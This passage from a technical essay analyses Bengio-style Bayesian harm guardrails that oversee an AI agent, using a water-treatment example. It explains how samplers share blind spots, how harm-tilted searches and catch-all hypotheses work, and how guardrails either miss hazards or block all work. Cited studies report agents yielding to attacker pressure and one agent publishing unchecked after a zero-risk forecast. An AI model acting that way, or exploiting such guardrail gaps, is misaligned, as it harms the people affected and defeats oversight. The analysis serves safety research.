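The remaining reply is *epistemic caution*, which means that the predictor rarely gives a probability near zero or one unless the posterior is also near that extreme. For a chosen level ρ, a failure is an answer within ρ/2 of zero or one when the posterior is more than ρ away from the same extreme. At ρ = 0.02, an estimate of 0.0018 for the configuration change is a failure, because the posterior gives 0.0287. Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of queries with failures tends to zero as training continues. The proof assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior on the queries it receives in deployment, and the result depends mostly on this assumption.

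They also caution that the result applies to the distribution of queries, not to each query. After a finite amount of training, a predictor may still be overconfident on some rare queries, much as an established scientific theory can fail in conditions that nobody has tested. Suppose one query in 1,000 concerns the dosing pumps. The guardrail could get all of them wrong and still have a failure rate of 0.1%. In 100,000 decisions, it would make 100 errors with the same cause. These queries could become much more common if an agent kept looking for changes that the guardrail would accept.

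For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, the paper offers a simpler argument. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so its guardrail becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior itself. The paper doesn't indicate how much computing power this would take. Even a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would leave out any hypothesis that the prior excludes.

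The theorem seems to have received little published discussion. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the general proposal, argues that the method would fall short for both practical and theoretical reasons, but it does not examine the theorem. The proposal's defenders therefore still need to answer the correlated-error objection. They may be able to, since nobody has measured how often trained predictors share a dangerous gap.

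Bengio and colleagues suggest testing their claim that R_shell is small by training several predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it. A builder could begin with simulated plants simple enough to compute the exact posterior, and count how many training runs produce a predictor that underestimates the harm on every dosing-pump question. If none of 100 independent runs did, the 95% upper limit on the frequency of this failure would be about 3%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

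## Searching for hypotheses that predict harm

The samplers described so far draw hypotheses in proportion to their posterior weight, whatever action the agent has proposed. A guardrail can also start from the action and look for reasons to refuse it. At the water-treatment plant, the search would take four steps:

1. Fix the action, which here is the configuration change.
2. Look for hypotheses that fit the plant's logs and predict harm from the change.
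3. Score each candidate's plausibility by multiplying its prior by its likelihood.
4. Add the candidates to the guardrail's list with those scores and apply the rejection rule again.

If the search finds T4, the hypothesis that the dosing pumps use the setting, the scorer should give it one twentieth of T1's weight. The average harm probability then rises from 0.0018 back to 0.0287, and the guardrail blocks the change.

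In his 2024 essay on cautious Scientist AI, Bengio proposed searching for hypotheses that predict harm. He compares this to the way people sometimes imagine a plausible catastrophe before they act, which makes them hesitate and perhaps choose a safer course. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues call such scenarios cautious "stories" and list the efficient search for a cautious but plausible theory as an open problem. The best theory to use depends on the proposed action, so the guardrail has to search while the agent waits. They suggest training a network in advance to make the search fast.

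Bengio's test rejects an action if the posterior of any one hypothesis, multiplied by its harm probability, exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is C, finding one such hypothesis proves that the average harm probability is also above C, because the other hypotheses can only add to it. T4's product of 0.027 is therefore enough to show that the average exceeds C. Failing to find such a hypothesis does not prove that the average is below C. Ten hypotheses that each had a posterior of 0.002 and a harm probability of 0.90 would contribute 0.0018 apiece, so none would trigger the test, but together they would put the average at 0.018 or more.

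### The harm-tilted distribution

The search should favour hypotheses that are both plausible and alarming, so it makes sense to sample them in proportion to the product of the two. Write h(T) for the probability of harm under hypothesis T:

tilted weight of T = P(T | D) × h(T) / [sum over all T′ of P(T′ | D) × h(T′)]

These weights form the *harm-tilted distribution*. At the plant, the sum is the posterior predictive harm, 0.0287:

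| Hypothesis | Posterior | Posterior × harm probability | Tilted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.60 | 0.0006 | 0.021 |
| T2 | 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.017 |
| T3 | 0.12 | 0.0006 | 0.021 |
| T4 | 0.03 | 0.0270 | 0.941 |

A single draw now finds T4 with probability 0.94 instead of 0.03. An ordinary sampler would need 93 draws for the same chance.

By Bayes' rule, the tilted distribution is also the posterior the guardrail would have if the engineers made the change and it caused harm. That is why 0.94 equals T4's posterior after the first accident in the earlier example. The search performs this update before the change is made, when the guardrail can still block it.

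The tilted draws are for finding hypotheses, and averaging them directly would give a badly wrong estimate. Their average harm probability is about 0.85, which is the probability that a second change would cause harm after a first one had. The guardrail has to return T4 to its ordinary weight before averaging.

The maximiser rule selects the hypothesis at the peak of the tilted distribution. Bengio and colleagues suggest finding it by sampling at a low or gradually falling temperature. At temperature τ, the search raises every weight to the power 1/τ and rescales, so a temperature of 0.5 squares the weights and gives T4 99.9% of the draws. Starting at a high temperature lets the search explore a wide range of hypotheses before it concentrates on those with the highest weights.

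A low temperature suits the maximiser rule, which needs only the peak, but it can make the search miss other hazards. If a second hazard had half of T4's product, the search would find it half as often as T4 at temperature 1 and about a thousand times less often at temperature 0.1. The worst-case rule needs the highest harm probability in the credible set, which may belong to a hypothesis far from the peak. For that rule I would keep the temperature near 1, or run several searches, each excluding the hypotheses already found.

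### Checking one sampler against the other

As before, R(T) is prior times likelihood, and Z is its sum over all hypotheses. The tilted sampler has its own normalising constant, Z_harm, the sum of R(T) × h(T). Dividing one by the other gives

Z_harm / Z = sum over T of [R(T) / Z] × h(T) = sum over T of P(T | D) × h(T)

which is the posterior predictive harm. Two separately trained flow networks, one for each distribution, learn estimates of these constants. Their ratio is a second estimate of the harm, which an engineer can compare with the average over the ordinary sampler's draws. If we choose units in which the true Z is 1, the plant gives these results:

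| Ordinary sampler | Tilted sampler | Average over ordinary draws | Z_harm / Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has T4 | Has T4 | 0.0287 | 0.0287 |
| Misses T4 | Has T4 | 0.00175 | 0.0296 |
| Has T4 | Misses T4 | 0.0287 | 0.0017 |
| Misses T4 | Misses T4 | 0.00175 | 0.00175 |

When only one sampler misses T4, the estimates differ by a factor of about 17. A guardrail that uses the larger estimate would then block the change. When both samplers miss T4, the estimates are identical and the guardrail approves the change.

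Statisticians use the same identity to improve accuracy, under the name *target-aware Bayesian inference*, which *Expectation Programming* (2021) credits to Rainforth and colleagues. In *Target-aware Bayesian inference via generalized thermodynamic integration*, Llorente, Martino and Delgado (2025) explain that the usual approach of sampling the posterior and then averaging is inefficient when the quantity to average is already known. With ideal sampling distributions, separate estimates of the constants would be exact for any number of samples, which direct averaging cannot achieve.

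Their own method goes from the posterior to the tilted distribution in small steps and estimates the ratio of the two constants directly. That may well be more accurate, but for a cross-check I would estimate the constants in separate runs, because a series of samples that starts in the region the ordinary sampler already covers could easily miss the same hypotheses.

The check also needs reasonably accurate constants. If each could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, their ratio could be wrong by a factor of 25, so errors in the constants alone could explain a discrepancy of 17.

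### When the tilted sampler misses T4 too

Tilting multiplies the odds of drawing T4 by about 514, which is its harm probability divided by the average for the other three. With the correct posterior, this changes the odds from about 32 to 1 against T4 to 16 to 1 in its favour. But if the builder tilts by reweighting draws from the ordinary sampler, and that sampler produces T4 only once in a million draws, T4 will make up only about one in 2,000 after reweighting. If the sampler never produces T4, reweighting leaves its probability at zero.

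Training a new network with R(T) × h(T) as its reward works better, because T4 then has the largest reward, 45 times the next largest. But the network can only learn this by visiting T4 during training, and it may never do so if none of the partly built hypotheses leading to T4 earns much reward. In that case, the tilted sampler is no better at finding T4 than the first one.

The problem is worse in Bengio's design because one network answers both kinds of query, so, he points out, a mode missing from the posterior would also be missing from the search for harmful hypotheses. His first remedy is to train the network on hypotheses from a separate, more exploratory generator, which would need to propose T4 only once to expose the gap.

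Bengio's second remedy is to include every theory people have already written down. These theories can have fairly high priors, because a hypothesis can refer to a published theory instead of spelling it out. Picking one entry from a catalogue of a million takes only about 20 bits. He hopes the system would then miss only theories that humans also miss.

That seems promising for general science, but T4 is a fact about one plant. It may appear only in an old maintenance log or in an electrician's memory, so somebody has to ask for it. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) uses this kind of expert knowledge in an automated search for failures.

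### What aircraft testing has learned

Engineers have long searched for failures that are too rare to turn up in ordinary simulations. In *rare-event simulation*, they draw conditions from a distribution that makes failure common, then reweight the results to estimate the true probability of failure. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely way a system can fail. A reinforcement learning agent chooses disturbances, such as changes in a pilot's actions, and a simulator computes the consequences. The agent's reward is lower when the disturbances are less likely, and lower still if the run ends without a failure. If we treat harm as either certain or impossible in each run, the most likely failure is the peak of a harm-tilted distribution.

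*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. A failure meant two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a failure in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. This is good evidence that a directed search can find failures that ordinary sampling misses.

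The other 82 two-aircraft encounters are harder to interpret because, according to the paper, either no near-collision was possible from those starting positions or the search failed to find it. Many of the failures the search found were very unlikely in practice, such as a pilot flying hard in the wrong direction before obeying the warning. The simulator also left out the early traffic alerts that would make some sudden manoeuvres rarer. A more useful finding was that all three aircraft in an encounter could receive conflicting instructions and fail to separate, a problem the development team already knew about.

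Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, note that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the likelihood of every other failure. This limit holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and they warn that the search can settle on a local optimum instead. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning discovered more likely failures than the tree search used in earlier work, so the most likely failure found by one search method does not provide a safe limit. The limit also applies to each failure separately, so many small risks can still add up.

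A more basic difference is that stress testing usually takes the simulator as given. It explores what could go wrong if one hypothesis about the world is correct, while the guardrail also has to account for other hypotheses that might be correct. If the setting has no effect on the dosing pumps in the simulator, no sequence of disturbances would reveal T4.

The 2018 paper also describes a test that ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side to find encounters in which only ACAS X failed. Across 2,700 encounters, the search returned 27,000 flight paths, 28 of which contained such a failure. This method would transfer well to a guardrail that compares an action with a safe default. The guardrail could look for hypotheses in which changing a configuration causes harm and leaving it alone does not. It would then avoid spending the search on hazards that exist either way.

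### Asking language models what could go wrong

A language model can propose failure scenarios without a simulator, so many builders will probably start with one. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 3,000 cases from hazard analyses in the car industry. Certified safety engineers produced the cases, which all concern a car that applies drive force when it shouldn't. The models first described the hazard, then rated the risk using a standard scheme.

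With three worked examples in the prompt, every model scored at least 0.956 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk, but none scored above 0.20 for the chain of events that leads to the hazard. Wu and colleagues describe the models' hazard narratives as often plausible, but the low scores suggest a plausible narrative can still omit the details that make a situation dangerous.

The risk ratings were poor as well. The best score for the overall safety level was 0.261 out of 1 on macro-F1, a measure that counts both misses and false alarms and gives each category equal weight. Across the nine models, 14.9% of the cases that needed a special safety level were rated "ordinary quality management is enough". Asking for step-by-step reasoning is not a reliable remedy, since it raised this error rate to 41.0%.

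False alarms are difficult to count because the answer key may be incomplete. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), researchers asked a language model which hazards could lead to which losses, using 75 pairs from a handbook on STPA, a hazard-analysis method. For a radiation-therapy system, the model found every link in the handbook's answers but also proposed too many others. The researchers examined these false alarms more closely and found that several were genuine links the experts had left out. A search for missing hypotheses will often face this difficulty, because its most valuable finds won't be in any answer key.

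Automated tests of AI agents can produce many scenarios. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) analysed 170 episodes in which an agent behaved unsafely. Four causes accounted for 143 of them, and the two most common were weak reasoning about who had authority to give an instruction and giving in to an attacker's pressure. A list of such causes is a useful source of candidate hypotheses, but it can't show how many hazards the scenarios missed. The narrow range of causes could also be partly due to how the scenarios were generated, rather than only to how the agents behave.

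Error rates are easier to measure for a model that only has to recognise danger. *HazardAuditor* (2026) tested a trained guard on 6,400 requests, half of them unsafe. The guard missed 596 of the unsafe requests, about 19%, and rejected 108 of the safe ones, about 3%. It caught 96.5% of the requests involving malicious code but only 43.0% of those involving resource abuse. A builder should measure a search's error rate separately for each kind of harm, because a search with a good overall rate can still miss more than half the cases in one category.

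*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies guardrails in which a language model forecasts the consequences of each action. Because most actions were safe, a model could miss many of the risky ones and still have high overall accuracy. Several models also detected a smaller share of the risks when forecasting further ahead. In digital office tasks, checking every action used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as running the agent without forecasts.

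### Scoring the candidates

These results suggest using language models to propose hypotheses and something else to score them. The car ratings are an indirect test, since they measure how often a driving situation arises and how bad it would be, not whether a hypothesis is true. But they give no reason to trust a language model's judgments of plausibility.

The ordinary sampler is also bad at scoring hypotheses. If it produces T4 once in a million draws and the guardrail uses that frequency as T4's weight, T4 adds only 0.0000009 to the average, so finding it has almost no effect on the guardrail's estimate. The scorer has to calculate prior times likelihood directly, which is feasible if the hypothesis is a short program that assigns probabilities to the logs.

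The calculation has to be quite accurate. The guardrail would still block the configuration change if the score for T4 were too low by a factor of three, but would approve it if the score were too low by a factor of four. Those factors correspond to about 1.6 and 2 bits of description length, a difference that could easily result from how somebody phrased T4.

Cautious stories are partial hypotheses, so the scorer has to fill in details, such as an alarm rate, before it can compare them with the logs. The search can help by looking for the details that fit the logs best. One completion that fits well gives a lower bound on the story's total weight, which may be enough to block an action, but a completion that fits poorly is no evidence that the story is false.

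### How far to tilt and when to stop

The builder can adjust the tilt by raising the harm probability to a power β, as Llorente and colleagues do for the intermediate steps of their method. At β = 0, the search draws from the ordinary posterior. T4 makes up 42% of the draws at β = 0.5, 94% at β = 1 and nearly all of them at β = 2.

A strongly tilted search depends heavily on its first estimate of the harm. If a quick calculation wrongly gave T4 a low harm probability, the search would almost never return T4 for a closer look. Running searches at several values of β reduces this risk, though the check on normalising constants needs β = 1.

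The severity of the potential harm can also guide the search. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) used a reward that combined the severity of a failure with its likelihood. A guardrail could do the same to find the worst outcomes first, as long as severity doesn't affect the plausibility score, because terrible consequences don't make a hypothesis more likely to be true.

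Most searches stop when they run out of time. *Adaptive Stress Testing* used 2,000 iterations for each two-aircraft encounter, a convenient limit with no particular connection to safety. A better rule would depend on how often the search rediscovers known hazards that the builder has removed from the training examples.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a plausible harmful hypothesis is missing, and the search finds 90% of such hypotheses. If the search finds nothing, the chance drops to 2.4%. But if the search can never reach half of these hypotheses, the chance is still 11% after a perfect search of the other half finds nothing. The test with known hazards may not reveal this gap, because people had already thought of those hazards.

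Bengio would prefer a mathematical proof that no hypothesis exceeds the threshold. He mentions *branch and bound* as one approach, which divides the hypotheses into groups and discards any group whose highest possible harm contribution is too small. This is possible in principle because the prior gives longer hypotheses less weight, so sufficiently long ones can be ignored. But if the best hypothesis takes 50 bits to write down and assigns the logs a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, length alone would rule out only hypotheses longer than about 1,057 bits, leaving far too many to check one by one. A practical proof would also have to show that whole groups of shorter hypotheses fit the data badly.

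Until then, the best protection against a shared blind spot is probably to make the searches as different as possible, by avoiding causes of failure that the samplers share and by starting some searches from engineers' suggestions. The scorer should use only the written hypothesis and the logs, so that it can't reject a candidate just because the sampler seldom produces it.

People and agents also need to be careful when a search finds no hypothesis that predicts harm. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation that it could publish something, and published it without checking further.

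### Whether a search for harm always finds some

A determined search can produce a hypothesis that predicts disaster for any action. For example, a configuration change might set off a device that a saboteur connected to the control network. If every such hypothesis could block an action, the agent would never act.

Scoring gives most of them negligible weight. Suppose the sabotage story fits the logs as well as T1, predicts certain harm, and takes 30 more bits to write down. Its weight is about a billion times smaller than T1's, so it adds less than 0.000000001 to the average. A story like this can push the average above C by itself only if it is at most about 60 times less probable than T1. That limits it to just under six more bits than T1, and T4 needs a little over four.

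The guardrail must also keep the harmless hypotheses in its calculation. If it averaged only over T3 and T4, the estimate would be 0.184 instead of 0.0287, and with T4 alone it would be 0.90. A subtler mistake of the same kind is to add a hypothesis in which a sabotage device works without adding the equally plausible one in which it is broken. A good independent estimate of Z would correct for both omissions, because it includes the weight of hypotheses that the search for harm was not designed to find.

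Scoring helps much less when the data can't distinguish the hypotheses. The hypothesis "T1 is right, except that this change causes harm" fits the logs perfectly because nobody has made the change, and someone could write a similar exception for any new action. Only the prior reduces its weight. If the exception takes ten extra bits to write, it adds about 0.0006 to the average, which is tolerable. If it takes five, it adds about 0.018, and the guardrail blocks everything new. The language for writing hypotheses sets this length, so it determines whether the agent can do anything unfamiliar.

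A large number of exceptions can also defeat the scoring. A thousand different ten-bit exceptions, each predicting that harm is certain, would together have almost as much weight as T1 and raise the average to nearly 0.4. Under the worst-case rule, just one of them in the credible set would block the change.

A builder can detect this kind of paralysis only by measuring how much useful work the agent still does. Zhao and colleagues reversed a guardrail's forecasts, so that it treated safe actions as risky and risky ones as safe. The agent's task completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. Because it accomplished so little, it had few opportunities to break the rules, and its safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1 out of 100.

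More specific warnings can do better. *SafePred* (2026) tested a guardrail that predicts the consequences of each action against a generic defence, using tasks with long-term risks. The agent complied with the safety policy every time with either one, but its success rate was 35.0% with the predictive guardrail and 2.3% with the generic defence. With no guardrail, it was 22.7%. The paper's analysis of the remaining failures found that such a guardrail is limited by its reasoning and the safety policy it uses.

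## Reserving probability for hypotheses nobody has conceived

A search for harmful hypotheses can miss the one that matters because no engineer has thought of it and no sampler or language model has generated it. A guardrail can allow for this by reserving some probability for a *catch-all*, the hypothesis "something not on the list". The builder then has to choose a probability for the catch-all and a probability of harm if it is true. Both numbers are hard to justify, and a careless choice can make the guardrail block almost every action or even make it less cautious than it was without the catch-all.

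### Why the list is probably incomplete

Scientists often accept a theory because they have excluded its competitors. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, calls this an eliminative inference. In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that such an inference can fail because the truth may be something nobody has imagined. Showing that light doesn't consist of particles wouldn't prove that it is a wave, whereas disproving one of two contradictory theorems in geometry does prove the other. A guardrail that approves an action because its search found no hypothesis predicting harm relies on the same kind of inference.

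The philosopher Kyle Stanford made a historical argument for this worry in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). According to Votsis's summary, he claims that scientists throughout history have failed to conceive of alternatives that were about as well confirmed as the theories they accepted. If that was true of past scientists, it is probably true of present ones too. *Review of the book Exceeding Our Grasp* points out that Stanford took his cases from biology, while philosophers had usually debated such questions with examples from physics.

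Critics reply that individual scientists can overlook an alternative without science as a whole overlooking it. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, considers two answers to this objection. The objection has some force for guardrails, since a builder can combine many searches, but the language models in the earlier benchmark all missed the same complex formulas. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don’t know can’t hurt you*, accepts that Stanford's argument is new. He describes it as a version of the claim that evidence can fit several theories, combined with a historical argument like the "pessimistic induction", which infers from the failure of past theories that present ones will probably fail too.

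A guardrail's builder doesn't need to settle this debate, because Stanford's conclusion concerns fundamental theories. A plant could dose chlorine correctly for decades under a mistaken theory of the atom. An unconceived alternative matters to the guardrail only if it predicts more or less harm from the proposed action than the known hypotheses do. T4, the hypothesis that the dosing pumps use the setting, concerns only local wiring. The history of science is a good reason to give the catch-all a probability above zero, but it doesn't provide a specific probability for a guardrail to use.

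### A hypothesis without a likelihood

Abner Shimony introduced the catch-all in 1970 to cover every hypothesis that nobody has seriously proposed. He thought of Bayesian inference as a comparison among the proposed hypotheses, and he suggested giving the catch-all no numerical prior.

The catch-all's likelihood is an even bigger problem. An engineer can calculate T1's likelihood from the plant's logs, but the catch-all's would be an average over hypotheses nobody has written down, weighted by priors nobody has assigned.

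The posterior of the catch-all hypothesis can depend heavily on the probability it assigns to the logs, which is unknown. Suppose its prior is 1%. If it assigns the logs the same probability as the listed hypotheses do on average, its posterior is also 1%. If it assigns them ten times that probability, its posterior is about 9%, and if it assigns them a tenth, about 0.1%. Over two years of daily logs, a relative difference of 0.3% in the probability of each day's entry compounds to a factor of about ten.

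In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science, or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* (1990), Wesley Salmon proposed avoiding the problem by comparing only the explicit hypotheses. Dividing one posterior by another cancels the catch-all term, so T1 is twenty times as probable as T4 whatever else might be true.

This is often all a scientist needs to choose between two theories. A guardrail, however, has to compare an absolute probability of harm with C. If it uses only the explicit hypotheses, the probability it calculates for the configuration change without T4 is 0.0018, but this assumes that the truth is on the list, which is the realizability assumption again. If the catch-all could have any posterior and any harm probability, the overall probability of harm could be anything from zero to one.

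### Adding a hypothesis later

John Earman, in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), described how scientists could "shave off" part of the catch-all's probability and give it to a newly proposed theory, leaving the older theories' probabilities unchanged. He was not satisfied with this method, because later theories would have to share a shrinking reserve, and he doubted that shaving off could describe a scientific revolution.

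A shrinking reserve could be dangerous at the plant. Suppose the builder has reserved only 0.005 for the catch-all when an engineer thinks of T4, whose proper weight is 0.03. Even if T4 receives the whole reserve, the average harm probability is only about 0.0062, so the guardrail still approves the change.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, avoid this by leaving the size of the reserve indefinite. They illustrate their *open-minded Bayesianism* with a food inspector who tests five restaurant dishes for salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The probability of that result is 10⁻¹⁰ for the careful kitchen and 0.00032 for the careless one. If she considered the two equally probable at the start, she is now almost certain that the kitchen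 is careless.

But five positives would be very surprising even in a careless kitchen, so the inspector thinks of a third hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated and always give a positive result. Under this hypothesis, the probability of five positives is one. With equal priors, the five results she already has make it 3,125 times as probable as the hypothesis of a careless kitchen.

To add a hypothesis, Wenmackers and Romeijn assign it a prior retroactively, calculate its likelihood on the old data, and scale the older hypotheses down by a common factor. If the new hypothesis gets posterior p, then

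new posterior of each old hypothesis = (1 − p) × its previous posterior

If the guardrail adds T4 back with probability 0.03, multiplying the weights of T1, T2 and T3 by 0.97 returns them to the values they had before T4 was lost. Their ratios to one another don't change, and the average harm probability rises back to 0.0287.

Wenmackers and Romeijn describe two ways to handle the catch-all hypothesis, which covers every possibility not on the list. The "vocal" version writes its prior and likelihood as unknown symbols, while the "silent" version leaves them out and makes every probability conditional on the truth being on the list. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend using the silent version until a new hypothesis appears, then using the vocal version to add it. The probabilities remain conditional, which they accept as a drawback of keeping an open mind.

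This is a good rule for a guardrail to follow after somebody has found T4, but it provides no protection before then. Wenmackers and Romeijn treat the decision to look for a new hypothesis as outside their model, though they expect surprising data to prompt it. The plant's logs contain no such surprise, because T1 fits them well.

*On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* proves that the rule also doesn't preserve the usual guarantee that a Bayesian's predictions will eventually merge with those of the true hypothesis. The guarantee can fail if people never stop adding false hypotheses tailored to the data already collected. Each new hypothesis fits the past data extremely well, so it can become the most probable even though it predicts badly.

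The paper's "forward-looking" repair stops a new hypothesis from gaining an advantage from old data by setting its likelihood on past observations equal to the probability the agent had given them. The food inspector's five positives would then no longer favour the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated. If its prior were one third, its probability would still be one third, and she would have to test more dishes. Each further positive would multiply its odds against the careless-kitchen hypothesis by five.

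The same convention could supply the catch-all's missing likelihood. If the builder assumes that unlisted hypotheses predict the logs exactly as well as the guardrail does, new data never change the catch-all's weight, which stays at a constant ε. This makes the arithmetic coherent but doesn't help the builder choose ε.

### When a safety argument may be wrong

Risk analysts meet the same problem when a report concludes that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a report gives the probability of catastrophe only if its argument is sound. The overall probability has another term:

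P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the overall risk is just over one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

A flaw rate of one in a thousand may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study which found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. The study estimated that the retraction rate would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even that rate would exclude the many serious errors that never lead to a retraction.

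Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test made a modelling error when they neglected a reaction involving lithium-7. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Neither error showed up in the experts' own calculations. Physicists could have written down the lithium-7 reaction in the language of the day, so it resembles a hypothesis that a sampler missed, while radioactivity was an unconceived alternative for Kelvin.

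The paper's main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists considered whether it might produce "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more strange matter. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, on the grounds that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in space without destroying the stars. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere, which is over a million times the stated risk.

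The argument did have a gap. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. After correcting for this, they estimated an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year. The original conclusion held, but the episode is good evidence that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument.

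The concern about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN was that it might create dangerous black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists published no probability of disaster, although the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. If there is any realistic chance that the safety argument is flawed, a number that small has practically no effect on the total probability of disaster.

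Ord and colleagues calculate how small P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound) would have to be for the experiment's risk to be acceptable. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the product must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They stress that these figures are illustrative, but they could find no plausible combination of the two probabilities that met the limit without substantial further argument.

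The formula applies to a guardrail. Let "sound" mean that the list contains a hypothesis adequate for predicting harm from this action. P(unsound) is the catch-all's weight, and P(harm | unsound) is the probability of harm under the catch-all. Ord and colleagues require a theory to be adequate rather than correct, since Newtonian mechanics is incorrect but good enough for many purposes. This condition is easier to satisfy than strict realizability, though a list that is adequate for one action may be inadequate for the next.

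Ord and colleagues agree that a flawed risk estimate can, in general, be too high, but when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. At the plant, the 0.0018 estimate could fall by at most 0.0018 but rise by more than 0.99.

### What people leave out of "all other problems"

The simplest way to choose a weight for the catch-all is to ask an expert how much the list has missed. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how well people make this kind of judgment in *Fault Trees*. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts what could go wrong into branches, and theirs showed why a car might fail to start.

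In an experiment described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), one group of college students saw a full tree with six main branches and a seventh called "all other problems". Two other groups each saw a tree with three of the six main branches removed. All the students were told that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. They estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

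Students who saw the full tree assigned 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". One pruned tree lacked the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. If the students who saw it had noticed what was missing, their figure for "all other problems" should have been six times as high, at 46.8%, but it only doubled. Most of the missing probability went to the three branches they could still see.

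Car mechanics averaging about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged a car less likely to fail to start. A guardrail that loses T4 and rescales the remaining weights makes a similar error, but for a different reason.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability means that people judge causes more likely when they come to mind easily. If credibility also contributes, a polished list of hypotheses could be risky in itself, because reviewers would assume that a competent author had included everything important.

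Asking for a cautious range may not help much. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give bounds they are 98% sure contain the true value, the value falls outside them 20% to 50% of the time. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it.

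These experiments show that an expert's unaided guess is a poor basis for the catch-all's weight, but they don't provide a correction factor for guardrails. The students' figure was too low by a factor of about three, and that factor depended on how much the experimenters had removed.

### Why a fixed catch-all only moves the threshold

Suppose the builder picks a weight ε anyway and cautiously assumes that harm is certain if the catch-all is true. Write h for the average harm probability over the listed hypotheses. The averaging rule now rejects an action if

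(1 − ε) × h + ε > C

which is the same as

h > (C − ε) / (1 − ε)

The catch-all has only lowered the threshold. A builder could make exactly the same decisions by deleting it and choosing a smaller C. With C = 0.01 and T4 missing, the results at the plant are:

| Weight of the catch-all, ε | Threshold for the listed average | Configuration change (h = 0.00175) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | Accept |
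| 0.005 | 0.0050 | Accept |
| 0.0085 | 0.0015 | Reject |
| 0.02 | Below zero | Reject, like every other action |

The guardrail blocks the change without blocking everything only if ε is between about 0.0083 and 0.01. Nobody could estimate the probability of unconceived hypotheses with that precision. Even within this range, the guardrail blocks the change because it blocks every action with an average above roughly 0.0015, not because it detects anything special about the dosing pumps. Giving the catch-all a lower harm probability doesn't solve the problem, because any constant value gives every action the same threshold.

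The other rejection rules behave worse. Under the worst-case rule, a catch-all of weight 0.005 enters the credible set and blocks every action if α = 0.003, but stays outside it and has no effect if α = 0.02. Under the maximiser rule, the same catch-all has a product of 0.005, so the rule selects it whenever every listed hypothesis has a smaller product. The guardrail would then reject the safest actions. Yet it could approve an action to which every listed hypothesis gave a harm probability of 0.009, because T1's product would be slightly larger than the catch-all's and the rule would select T1 instead.

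A constant catch-all can even make the 2026 rule less cautious. With T4 on the list, the change and the default have harm probabilities of 0.0287 and 0.001, so the change exceeds the default by 3.4 in log-odds. Adding a catch-all of 0.005 to both raises the probabilities to about 0.034 and 0.006 and reduces the excess to 1.75. With a margin of m = 2.3, the guardrail then approves a change it would have blocked without the catch-all.

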